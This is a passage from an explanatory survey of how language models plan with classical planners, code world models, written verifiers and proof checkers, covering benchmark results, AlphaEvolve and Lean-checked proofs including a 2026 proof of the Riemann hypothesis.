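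The language models and planners were good at different things. In Spanner, a man walks down a one-way path to a gate, where he must tighten several nuts, and each spanner works only once. The solution is to pick up every spanner along the way. A language model can work out this rule and apply it to a path of any length, and both GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks. A planner that searches step by step may move the man past a spanner he will need later, and he can't go back for it. LAMA solved only 15 tasks. In Rovers, where several vehicles must divide up many different jobs, Scorpion Maidu solved almost twice as many tasks as Gemini. Using whichever of the two did better in each domain would have solved 279 of the 360 tasks.

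The planners also needed far less computing power. They typically solved a task within seconds, using one core and at most 8 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialized chips. Corrêa and colleagues say planners are still clearly better when the task requires the shortest possible plan. So if a problem is already in PDDL, it makes sense to try a planner first, then a language model if that fails.

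### When translation still improves results

Most requests do not arrive in PDDL, so it is more practical to compare a language model that solves the problem directly with one that translates it for a planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches using several recent models. In the planner approach, the language model writes both the domain file and the problem file. Further calls to the model then repair the files up to four times, using error messages from the planner and VAL.

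On four PlanBench domains, GPT-5.4 alone solved between 7% and 49% of the problems. With the planner, it solved 90% in one domain and 100% in the other three. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without the planner. GPT-5.4 alone averaged 28%, far below the 77% that the smaller and older GPT-5-mini achieved alone, so the low scores may reflect how long GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering more than what it can do. The planner also raised GPT-5-mini's average, to 92%.

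On the longest SokoBench corridors (90 to 100 squares), using a planner raised GPT-5's success rate from 34% to 40%, but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. When a model can already solve a problem directly, translating the problem into PDDL gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

La Malfa and colleagues found no clear benefit for frontier models on trip planning, meeting planning and calendar scheduling. In calendar scheduling, GPT-5.4 scored 83% alone and 85% with the planner. All three tasks are mainly constraint problems, which are awkward to express in PDDL, so the result does not contradict Z3's success on TravelPlanner. The grading was also unreliable. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched the official answer, and when it graded the same set of plans three times, the success rate varied by up to 12 percentage points. Some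 scheduling problems had several valid solutions but only one official answer.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) helps explain why a planner can be useful even to a model that understands the individual actions. The study tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about PDDL problems. Some questions were about single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what state an action leads to. Others were about the whole space of possibilities, such as whether a certain situation can ever arise (reachability). In the delivery example, a single-step question might be where the package is after loading, and a reachability question might be whether a package too heavy for every truck can ever leave the depot.

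Huang and colleagues then used a statistical method from educational testing to work out how many separate abilities lay behind the scores. The version that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had two abilities, which combine by multiplication:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's levels of the two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the levels a question requires, and σ turns each difference into a probability. Because the probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 18%.

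Tracking states step by step improved with model size and longer reasoning, but reasoning about which states are reachable hardly improved. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 93% of questions about whether a plan was valid and 76% of those about the result of an action, but only 57% of those about reachability. Its reachability score rose to 70% when the researchers supplied a full list of the reachable states. When the model had to write its own program to produce the list, it scored only 35%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly or missed some states. Whenever the program listed the states correctly, the final answer was right. Supplying a list made no real difference on reachability questions that asked the model to identify facts that every successful plan must bring about.

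A world model predicts the next state, but working out what is reachable requires a search that applies those predictions many times. The weakness Huang and colleagues found in these models is therefore closer to LeCun's complaint that LLMs do not search than to Marcus's complaint that they keep no record of the world. Huang and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on long plans suggests that such models may be better at this kind of search, although the Spanner tasks show that a good rule can sometimes replace an exhaustive search.

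### Language models that write the search program

A language model can also contribute to the search without carrying it out. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), also by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, it writes the heuristic, the code that estimates how far a state is from the goal. An ordinary search program uses this estimate to decide which state to explore next. A bad heuristic can slow the search but cannot make it return an invalid plan. The resulting planner solved more tasks than one using FF, a standard heuristic that most leading planners build on, even though it ran in Python and the FF planner ran in C++, a much faster language. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the same idea to problems with numerical quantities, including some that are hard to express in PDDL, and its method matches the leading planners for such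 problems in many cases.

Chen and colleagues went further and asked language models for a complete policy, a Python program that picks the next action in any state of a given domain. If the program picks an impossible action, the surrounding code substitutes a random possible one. A run counts as a success only when it reaches the goal, so any plan it returns is valid. These policies solved 563 of 900 competition problems, compared with 557 for LAMA. They solved every problem in six domains but none in Floortile or Sokoban. Some of their Transport plans were also up to 100 times as costly as LAMA's, partly because the policy sometimes took random actions that undid earlier ones. When Chen and colleagues used small practice problems to choose between a policy and a heuristic search for each domain, the total solved rose to 630.

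Such tests can't show that a program works on every problem in its domain, so *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* adds a proof that Lean can check. GPT-5.6-Sol produced a program with a valid proof for 12 of 13 domains, taking 9 to 54 minutes for each. In Transport, the remaining domain, the program solved all the test problems, but the model could not prove that it always would. The researchers supplied each domain's PDDL file, an outline of a strategy, and a formal description of which problems count as valid. In Spanner, for example, that description requires at least as many spanners as nuts. The proof covers every problem that fits the description, so a mistake in the description could still leave a real problem without a guarantee.

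## Can a language model write the simulator or verifier it lacks?

In most of the systems described so far, people wrote the rules that the planner or verifier relied on, so these systems work only where someone has already described how the world responds to actions. Language models can now write these descriptions, in PDDL or as ordinary programs, and planners can often use the results. But first drafts usually contain errors, and the language model needs outside evidence to find them.

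### Turning descriptions of actions into PDDL

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 write domain files covering 41 actions in three domains. The largest was a household in which a one-armed robot had 22 skills. GPT-4 wrote each action's preconditions and effects from a short English description, two examples from Blocksworld, background on the domain, and a list of the facts it had already defined. The researchers went through all the actions twice because a later action may introduce a fact that matters for an earlier one. For example, GPT-4 might leave out the fact that a cupboard can be closed until it has written the action for opening furniture.

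Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in the drafts. Three were syntax errors, which an automatic checker can catch, and the other 56 were factual. GPT-4's preconditions for picking up an object omitted the requirement that nothing be stacked on top of it. Another draft left out that the robot can no longer pick up food after mashing it. Nobody can be sure of having listed everything an action requires, a difficulty that philosophers call the qualification problem.

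To correct the factual errors, GPT-4 translated its PDDL back into English, a person pointed out what was wrong, and GPT-4 rewrote the file. It took 59 messages to fix all 56. GPT-3.5-Turbo made over 350 errors in its own drafts. When the researchers asked it to correct GPT-4's errors, it failed to fix them all and sometimes introduced new ones. Guan and colleagues then tried GPT-4's corrected files on 48 planning tasks:

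| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with feedback from VAL, using the corrected files | 48% | 33% |
| Planner using the corrected files | 95% | 100% |

The planner failed only when GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal. People corrected each domain once and could reuse it for every later task. That is much less work than checking every plan, but people still had to supply the knowledge GPT-4 lacked about stacked objects and mashed food. The domain files also lacked rules against actions nobody had thought to forbid. For example, the planner sometimes put an unused knife on a toaster, which GPT-4 rarely did when it planned by itself.

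### Programs that predict the next state

A code world model is a program, usually in Python, that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* contrasts this with having the language model itself predict the outcome of every action. A finished program runs without further calls to the language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), another survey, points out that the program also gives the same answer each time and that people can inspect and replay it.

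Most systems of this kind build and use the program in a loop:

1. The system records some transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. The language model writes a program that should reproduce them.
3. A test runs the program on every recorded transition and reports any mismatch.
4. The language model repairs the program, and the test runs again.
5. A search algorithm tries out sequences of actions inside the program and picks a promising one.
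6. The agent acts, and the outcomes join the record.

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) added a requirement to step 2. The program had to fit the agent's past experience and be optimistic, meaning that a planner using it could find a way to earn a reward. This leads the agent to explore. If it follows the plan and no reward arrives, the program has to fit that result too. WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, and less computing than agents that call a language model at every step. It could also carry its knowledge to a new environment by editing the code.

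### A wrong rule and its repair

Suppose an agent is playing an unfamiliar game on a row of squares numbered 0 to 7. Squares 3 and 4 are white and the others are gray. The agent starts on square 0 and wants to reach square 6. It presses "right" twice, moving to square 1 and then to square 2, so the language model writes a rule that fits both moves:

```
def move_right(x, white):
    return x + 1
```

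With this rule, the search finds a plan of four more presses. The program predicts that the first press will take the player to square 3, but the player lands on square 5. The system stops the plan there and reports the mismatch.

The language model could add a special case, so that pressing "right" on square 2 leads to square 5. That would reproduce all three recorded moves. So would a more general rule, in which the player slides across white squares like a car on ice:

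```
def move_right(x, white):
    x = x + 1
    while x in white:
        x = x + 1
    return x
```

Both versions correctly predict that one more press reaches square 6. If the next level has white squares in other places, only the second will still work. But the second may also be wrong, because it would slide the player off the board if the white squares ran to the edge. The agent has never seen what happens there, so no recorded move can show whether it is.

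### Results on games

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five playthroughs. Gemini used them to write a program that simulates the game, then repaired it until it passed all the tests or the budget ran out. The system chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations inside the program and favors the moves that lead to good results. It played against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the same rules and records but chose its moves directly.

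The program-based player beat or matched Gemini in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented for the study. Gemini was therefore better at writing down how a game works than at playing it. In the five games without hidden information, the programs were correct, and the player using them did about as well as one that searched with the real game code.

Card games were harder because the program also has to infer what the other player holds. In gin rummy, the program still predicted fewer than 80% of new transitions correctly after 500 calls to the language model. Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to the game's complicated scoring. The system still did at least as well as Gemini at the game, because Gemini played very badly.

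Having the rules helped a lot in these tests. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid-based games, doesn't give the player any. The player has to find out what each button does and what the goal is, and scores more for finishing levels in fewer actions relative to people who are new to the game. Frontier AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Two months later, Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, reported an agent that averaged 58% on the 25 public games and completed 15 of them. It used GPT-5.5 to write a program for each game and repair it in much the same way as in the sliding example. The agent was also prompted regularly to replace special cases with shared rules.

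In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov then tested which parts of this design mattered. One version of the agent only had to keep written notes on how the game worked. A second also had to maintain a program, a third received prompts to simplify that program, and a fourth also had to test it against every recorded screen. The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up with an updated system.

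| Model and reasoning effort | Notes only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

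With GPT-5.6-Sol, the tested version completed all 183 levels at both settings. At maximum effort it took 7,758 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. The version with notes also finished every level at maximum effort, in 10,111 actions and at less than a third of the computing cost.

Agents that maintained a program with tests scored highest in every row, but using a better language model made a larger difference. Maintaining a program without tests lowered GPT-5.5's scores. These results count against the second step of the skeptic argument, at least for small worlds with exact rules, because the best agent learned how unfamiliar games responded to its actions and planned more efficiently than people did. They don't show that the neural network contained the whole model of the game, because even the version with notes could write and run short scripts, and its notes were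 an external record of the kind Marcus says LLMs lack.

The public games are also easier than the benchmark's private ones, and they came out before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, so both models may have seen material about them in training. Each version played each game only once, and a single run could score very low. In one game, the tested version with GPT-5.5 scored 4.8 at extra high effort but 85.9 at the lower setting.

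### What the observations leave out

A program that reproduces every recorded transition can still lack a rule that matters in competent play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) demonstrates this with a small board game whose tiebreak rule decided only 2.5% of games played at random, but about half of those between competent players. A program without this rule could score 100% on a test of random games, and it was right about more than 98% of the states that the search visited. Yet a player using such a program scored 40.4% against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had them.

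Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm from a rule that the test never encounters:

expected loss = c × (1 − r)ᴺ

Here c is how much a player loses by not knowing the rule (0.091 in this game, or about nine percentage points), r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games in the test. If r is 2.5%, a 20-game test has a 60% chance of missing the rule, and a 100-game test has an 8% chance.

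When the written instructions left out the rule, GPT-5.4 failed to infer it from examples, even ones chosen to show it. Rodionov's agents inferred rules without any instructions, sometimes using the same model, probably because they could choose their own experiments and typically worked on a game for hours, whereas Aguilar Martín's system allowed at most five rounds of repair.

Which observations a system gathers can matter more than how many. Aguilar Martín also built a game in which a faulty program passed 8,156 checks without a mismatch and then lost every match. The checks came from 2,000 random games. Replacing one of these with a game played by a competent player exposed the fault.

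An agent that follows its own plans has an advantage here because it collects observations in the situations those plans lead to, so it tends to find the program's errors where they affect the outcome. But it finds each error by making a real mistake. In ARC-AGI-3 it can restart the level, but a driver cannot safely learn about ice by skidding into a junction.

### A small learned model as a second opinion

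Instead of writing a program, a system can train a small neural network on recorded transitions and use it to check the language model's expectations. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, call their version Hybrid World-Model Planning. The small network predicts the result of each available action and estimates how risky and useful it is. The language model sees a shortlist of these predictions, picks an action, and states what it expects to change. The system then measures how far the two predictions agree:

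C = (number of changes both predict) / (number of changes at least one predicts)

Suppose the language model predicts that an action will complete tasks 1 and 2, while the small network predicts that it will complete only task 1. Then C = 1/2. If C is high, the action goes ahead. An intermediate value raises the estimated risk, and a low value sends the disagreement back to the language model, which can revise its prediction or choose another action.

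Song and Cai's main result, a rise in task success from 66.8% to 83.8%, comes from a simulated agent whose behavior they had matched to GPT-4o-mini. When they ran GPT-4o-mini itself on the same four benchmarks, it succeeded in every completed run, with or without the small network. Adding the network cut the share of wrong predictions from 17.6% to 3.5% and increased token use by about 20%. The tasks were evidently easy enough for GPT-4o-mini to complete despite some wrong predictions. On a different task, following links through a database of facts, success rose from 83.3% to 87.2%.

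This design is attractive because its two predictors learn from different material, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. The language model relies mostly on text, and the small network on what happened in this particular environment. However, Song and Cai trained the network on accurate transitions from environments with clearly defined states. Like a code world model, it would be unreliable wherever its training data had gaps.

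### How well do language models write verifiers?

Language models can also write verifiers, including reward functions that score a simulated robot's behavior. A verifier often has a harder job than a solver, because it has to accept every correct answer and reject every incorrect one, while a solver only has to produce one correct answer.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested this in October on 222 tasks, such as calling the right software tools, changing a customer's records, or fixing a bug. An agent received the same instructions as someone solving the task and wrote a program to judge solutions. The researchers then ran it on hidden solutions, 4,993 in all, including unusual correct ones and deliberate attempts to fool it. The score is

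score = % of correct solutions accepted + % of wrong solutions rejected − 100

so a verifier that accepts or rejects everything gets 0, and a perfect one gets 100. In a common setup, the 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1. The best, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67.4% of correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of wrong ones.

Suppose a generate-and-test loop has a proposer that gets 200 of 1,000 attempts right and a verifier that performs at GPT-6 Astra's average rates. The verifier would accept about 135 correct attempts and 43 wrong ones, so almost a quarter of the accepted answers would be wrong. The loop would lack the soundness that made LLM-Modulo attractive.

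Every model's verifiers were worse at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones. Among the nine models that Yin and colleagues examined more closely, 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to a task. The verifiers did worst when they had to judge an agent's interactions or the resulting state, accepting only 28% of correct solutions on average. On tasks that only required checking tool calls, they accepted 79%.

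The agents could test their verifiers before submitting them, but often missed the problem. In one banking task, a correct solution could include a harmless query about the customer's past disputes. GPT-6 Astra left this query off its verifier's list of permitted tools, so the verifier rejected all nine correct solutions. The trial solution it wrote to test the verifier also left out the query, so the test could not reveal the error. A language model that writes both a code world model and its tests could likewise build the same false assumption into both, though this risk is lower when the tests come from recorded outcomes.

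Verifiers written by people can also be unreliable. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and discarded 45 because the official verifiers or answer keys were faulty. In 35 of the discarded tasks, the verifier counted skipped tests as passed.

Labeled examples can help a language model find mistakes in the checks it writes. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) gave models answers marked as right or wrong. Each model wrote several small sets of Python checks, looked at examples the checks had misjudged, and revised the checks over 20 rounds of search. On a benchmark of complex function calls, the F1 of GPT-5.4's checks rose from 30.1 to 85.1. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if the checks accept most correct answers and few wrong ones. Letting a language model use the finished checks as a tool raised its accuracy by up to 17 percentage points.

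Those F1 scores are for answers written by GPT-4.1, the model whose answers had guided the search. When the researchers applied the same function-call checks to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the final checks written by GPT-5.4 scored 49.7, no better than its first draft, but those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 23.7 to 74.3. The method also needs a person or program to label the examples. In this study, the labels came from each benchmark's own grading program, so every task already had a verifier.

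## How far have proof checkers and running code taken these systems?

Language models often write unreliable verifiers, so their most impressive results come from fields where a good one already exists. In many mathematical problems, a short program can measure how good a candidate solution is, and a proof checker can establish that an argument is correct. With verifiers like these, language models have improved on published solutions to research problems and, in November 2026, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

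### Evolving a program

Suppose the task is to draw as many lines as possible between 50 points without creating a loop of three or four lines. Ordinary local search starts from a random drawing, adds or removes one line at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the score. The score is the number of lines, minus a penalty for forbidden loops. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, use this problem to explain two systems from Google DeepMind, FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve. Both search through programs that produce drawings, instead of through the drawings themselves:

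1. The user supplies a few simple starting programs and an evaluator, which runs a program and scores the result.
2. The system picks some of the best programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
3. The language model writes altered versions, called mutations.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. The higher-scoring programs become the parents of the next round.

For example, the first program might place the points in a circle and connect each one to its neighbors, which gives 50 lines. One mutation also connects each point to the one opposite, which brings the total to 75 lines but creates loops of four, so the program scores lower. Another mutation instead connects every second point to the one seven places further on. This also gives 75 lines but creates no forbidden loops, so the system keeps the program for the language model to build on. The best possible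 drawing, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 lines.

A language model call takes far more computation than adding a line to a drawing, but the search may need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. Georgiev and colleagues suggest this is because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while most of the mediocre ones where a local search gets stuck do not. The evaluator ranks candidates, unlike LLM-Modulo's hard critics, so a mediocre program can still be a useful step toward a good one.

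FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. It also found better rules for packing items into bins. AlphaEvolve works on a larger scale:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
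| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips in parallel |
| Language model samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| What the prompt contains | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, further context and feedback |
| What the system optimizes | One score | One or several scores |

When scoring takes very little compute, ordinary local search can still do better than search guided by a language model, because it can try far more candidates. AlphaEvolve's *search mode* combines the two approaches. The evolving program is itself a search procedure. It gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best drawing it can, and it receives that drawing's score. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

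Each new procedure starts from the best drawing found so far and has to improve on it. Early in a run, this favors procedures that explore widely, and later it favors ones that make small, specialized adjustments. Several procedures in sequence may produce the final drawing. It can be hard to understand how they reached it, but mathematicians can still study the drawing itself.

In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that solves a problem at any size, such as for any number of points. The evaluator tests the program on a range of sizes. The hope is that the language model will find a pattern in the solutions for small cases and turn it into a general rule.

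### What AlphaEvolve found on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. They say experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. They think AlphaEvolve's main advantage is that it can work on many problems without close expert supervision of each.

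AlphaEvolve failed to reach the best known solution on some problems. It did best when the score rose smoothly as candidates improved, and sometimes struggled otherwise. If every candidate but the perfect one scores zero, the system cannot use the scores to choose which failed candidates to build on. People supplied the evaluator for each problem and could add expert advice to the prompt.

A high score is also not a proof. A program that gives the right answer for every size from 1 to 20 might fail at 21. In one case, Georgiev and colleagues obtained a proof by passing the result through two more AI systems. The finite field Kakeya problem asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons at length, then proved that the construction works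 and derived a formula for its size. AlphaProof, a system trained to write formal proofs, translated the argument into Lean, which checked it.

Two of AlphaEvolve's constructions also gave Tao ideas for separate papers. One was for a related question, the Nikodym problem, and AlphaEvolve found the other in search mode.

### How a proof assistant divides the work

A proof assistant separates finding a proof from checking it. Anyone or anything can do the finding, including a language model. The checking falls to a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes Lean as built around this one trusted component. For example, this Lean code states and proves that any number divisible by 4 is divisible by 2:

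```
theorem two_divides (n : Nat) (h : 4 ∣ n) : 2 ∣ n := by
  omega
```

The first line is the statement. In the second, `omega` calls a program that searches for proofs about whole numbers. The kernel checks the detailed proof this program produces, and would reject it if a bug in `omega` had made it faulty. Swapping the 4 and the 2 would make the statement false, since 2 is divisible by 2 but not by 4, so no valid proof could exist.

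Lean also works as a simulator. After each proof step, it computes what remains to be proved, so a language model does not have to predict this.

The formal statement may still differ from what a mathematician meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A careless version in Lean might allow any natural number, which in Lean includes zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

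This mistake would be noticed quickly, since nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but says too little is harder to notice, because the proof checker will still accept its proof. Sometimes the formal statement leaves out the main result altogether. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 papers whose code does not state the main theorem. One paper presents a proof of an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered more than that.

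### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, it says that

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

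The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after checking four things:

- **The statement is right.** Alpöge used Mathlib's existing definition, which experts in number theory had already examined.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
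- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted it, including Lean's official kernel and others written in different programming languages.

A proof could also pass the checker by relying on a convenient added assumption. Andrew Sutherland of MIT looked for this and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he found only Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers, con-leche, checked all 1,468,418 declarations (such as definitions and theorems) in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

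Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision. Unlike the unreliable verifiers in VerifierBench, con-leche came with a proof. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that the proof shows anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself is inconsistent. Lean's official kernel checked this proof. The compiler that builds con-leche could still contain a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions. These precautions followed the discovery of several bugs in Lean's checkers earlier in the year.

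Alpöge mostly contributed a sense of direction. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with a simpler setting and guided the work toward one in which two ideas might combine, and he says a key suggestion near the end came from Claude. McBurnett (2026) quotes him in *After the heroes* as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

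The checkers established that the theorem is true, but not why. McBurnett notes that nobody has read all 17 million lines, and quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". A person or an AI still has to extract a readable argument from the code. This makes the result more striking for the skeptic argument, because a language model helped to solve a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years, and the checkers could confirm the result without anyone following the reasoning.

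### Formalizing proofs that people had already found

Two other large projects of 2026 started from mathematicians' published proofs. The agents had to rewrite these proofs in Lean and fill in every step that the mathematicians had left to the reader.

In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard, who had £1 million over five years for his own formalization project, compiled the code and confirmed that it proves the right statement. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he says the proof follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument and adds essentially no new mathematics. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was sound. He thinks the achievement shows how quickly AI can now formalize thousands of pages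 of difficult research.

Dozens of agents did the work under one researcher's direction. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They recovered after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a hard statement into parts or look up which parts were ready to prove. Each proof sat in its own file and compiled separately. If the checker is sound, an agent can rely on another agent's proved lemma (an intermediate theorem) without reading the proof, so one agent's bad reasoning does not spread to the others.

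Anthropic later repeated the project with 1,000 agents, but without Prove2Me or a researcher in charge. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the second run took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first, and produced a proof one-seventh as long. One agent led and the other 999 helped, sharing notes and claiming tasks through an ordinary database. Anthropic gave the agents a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof, the definitions they needed, 47 lemmas already proved in the first project, and 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were intermediate results leading to the theorem. People had therefore chosen the main steps of the proof, but the agents had to work out how to get from one to the next.

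The classification of finite simple groups was a larger job. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete took some 100 mathematicians about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

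*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the agents worked from a plan whose statements came from 139 papers and books. Most of the errors in this literature were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but in 34 places the project had to depart significantly from the published record. The most serious problem was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and the final proof takes a different route. So even when people supplied the outline, using a checker that rejects proofs with gaps exposed mistakes that expert readers had missed.

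Here, the statement itself is hard to check. Buzzard estimates that it rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and by mid-November he had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom proved the theorem. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. The proof is less reassuring about the opposite mistake, because a definition that let in groups that don't belong would only make the theorem weaker, and its proof might still pass.

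### Proving that software cannot crash

The same method works on software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Such proofs had previously taken experts years.

Each proof began with a fuzz test, a program that feeds a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any crash it. Fuzz tests cannot rule out bugs, because even a ten-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values, and trying a million per second would take roughly 38 billion years. The researchers converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications automatically, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes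 could cause a crash. It wrote about 180 million lines for Rocq, another proof assistant, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

People supplied the libraries and the fuzz tests, and defined what counted as a failure. In many cases, the first attempt at a proof revealed a bug in the library. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured files.

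The proofs apply to the compiled code that the processor runs, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. However, they cover only RISC-V builds, and only the parts of a library that its fuzz test uses. A program without memory errors can still give wrong answers, and proving that the answers are right requires a specification of what they should be. The zlib file format has one, and Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to it.

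### Why none of this required predicting the world

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models cannot pursue a goal over many steps. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem took thousands of interdependent steps, and the 1,000 agents in the second project had no researcher to steer them. The work also required judgment about which lemmas would eventually lead to the theorem, because Lean's kernel can only check whether a lemma is proved.

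But the agents never had to predict how a physical object or another person would respond. In LeCun's terms, the state is the list of statements still to be proved, an action is a step in the proof, and Lean computes the next state exactly. AlphaEvolve doesn't have to predict how well a program will perform, because the evaluator runs it. An error wastes some computing time, and the system can try again as often as its computing budget allows.

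Success also has an exact definition in these fields. A mathematician can state the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis in a couple of lines, and a candidate proof either meets it or does not. There is no comparable definition of success for persuading a supplier to lower its prices. A program can check whether an email mentions the right product, but its rules don't determine how the supplier will react. An agent planning the negotiation would need to predict that reaction or send the email to find out.

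Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including building better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he is right, an agent could become much more capable through work that requires little knowledge of how the physical or social world responds.

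## Do plans checked in simulation work on real robots?

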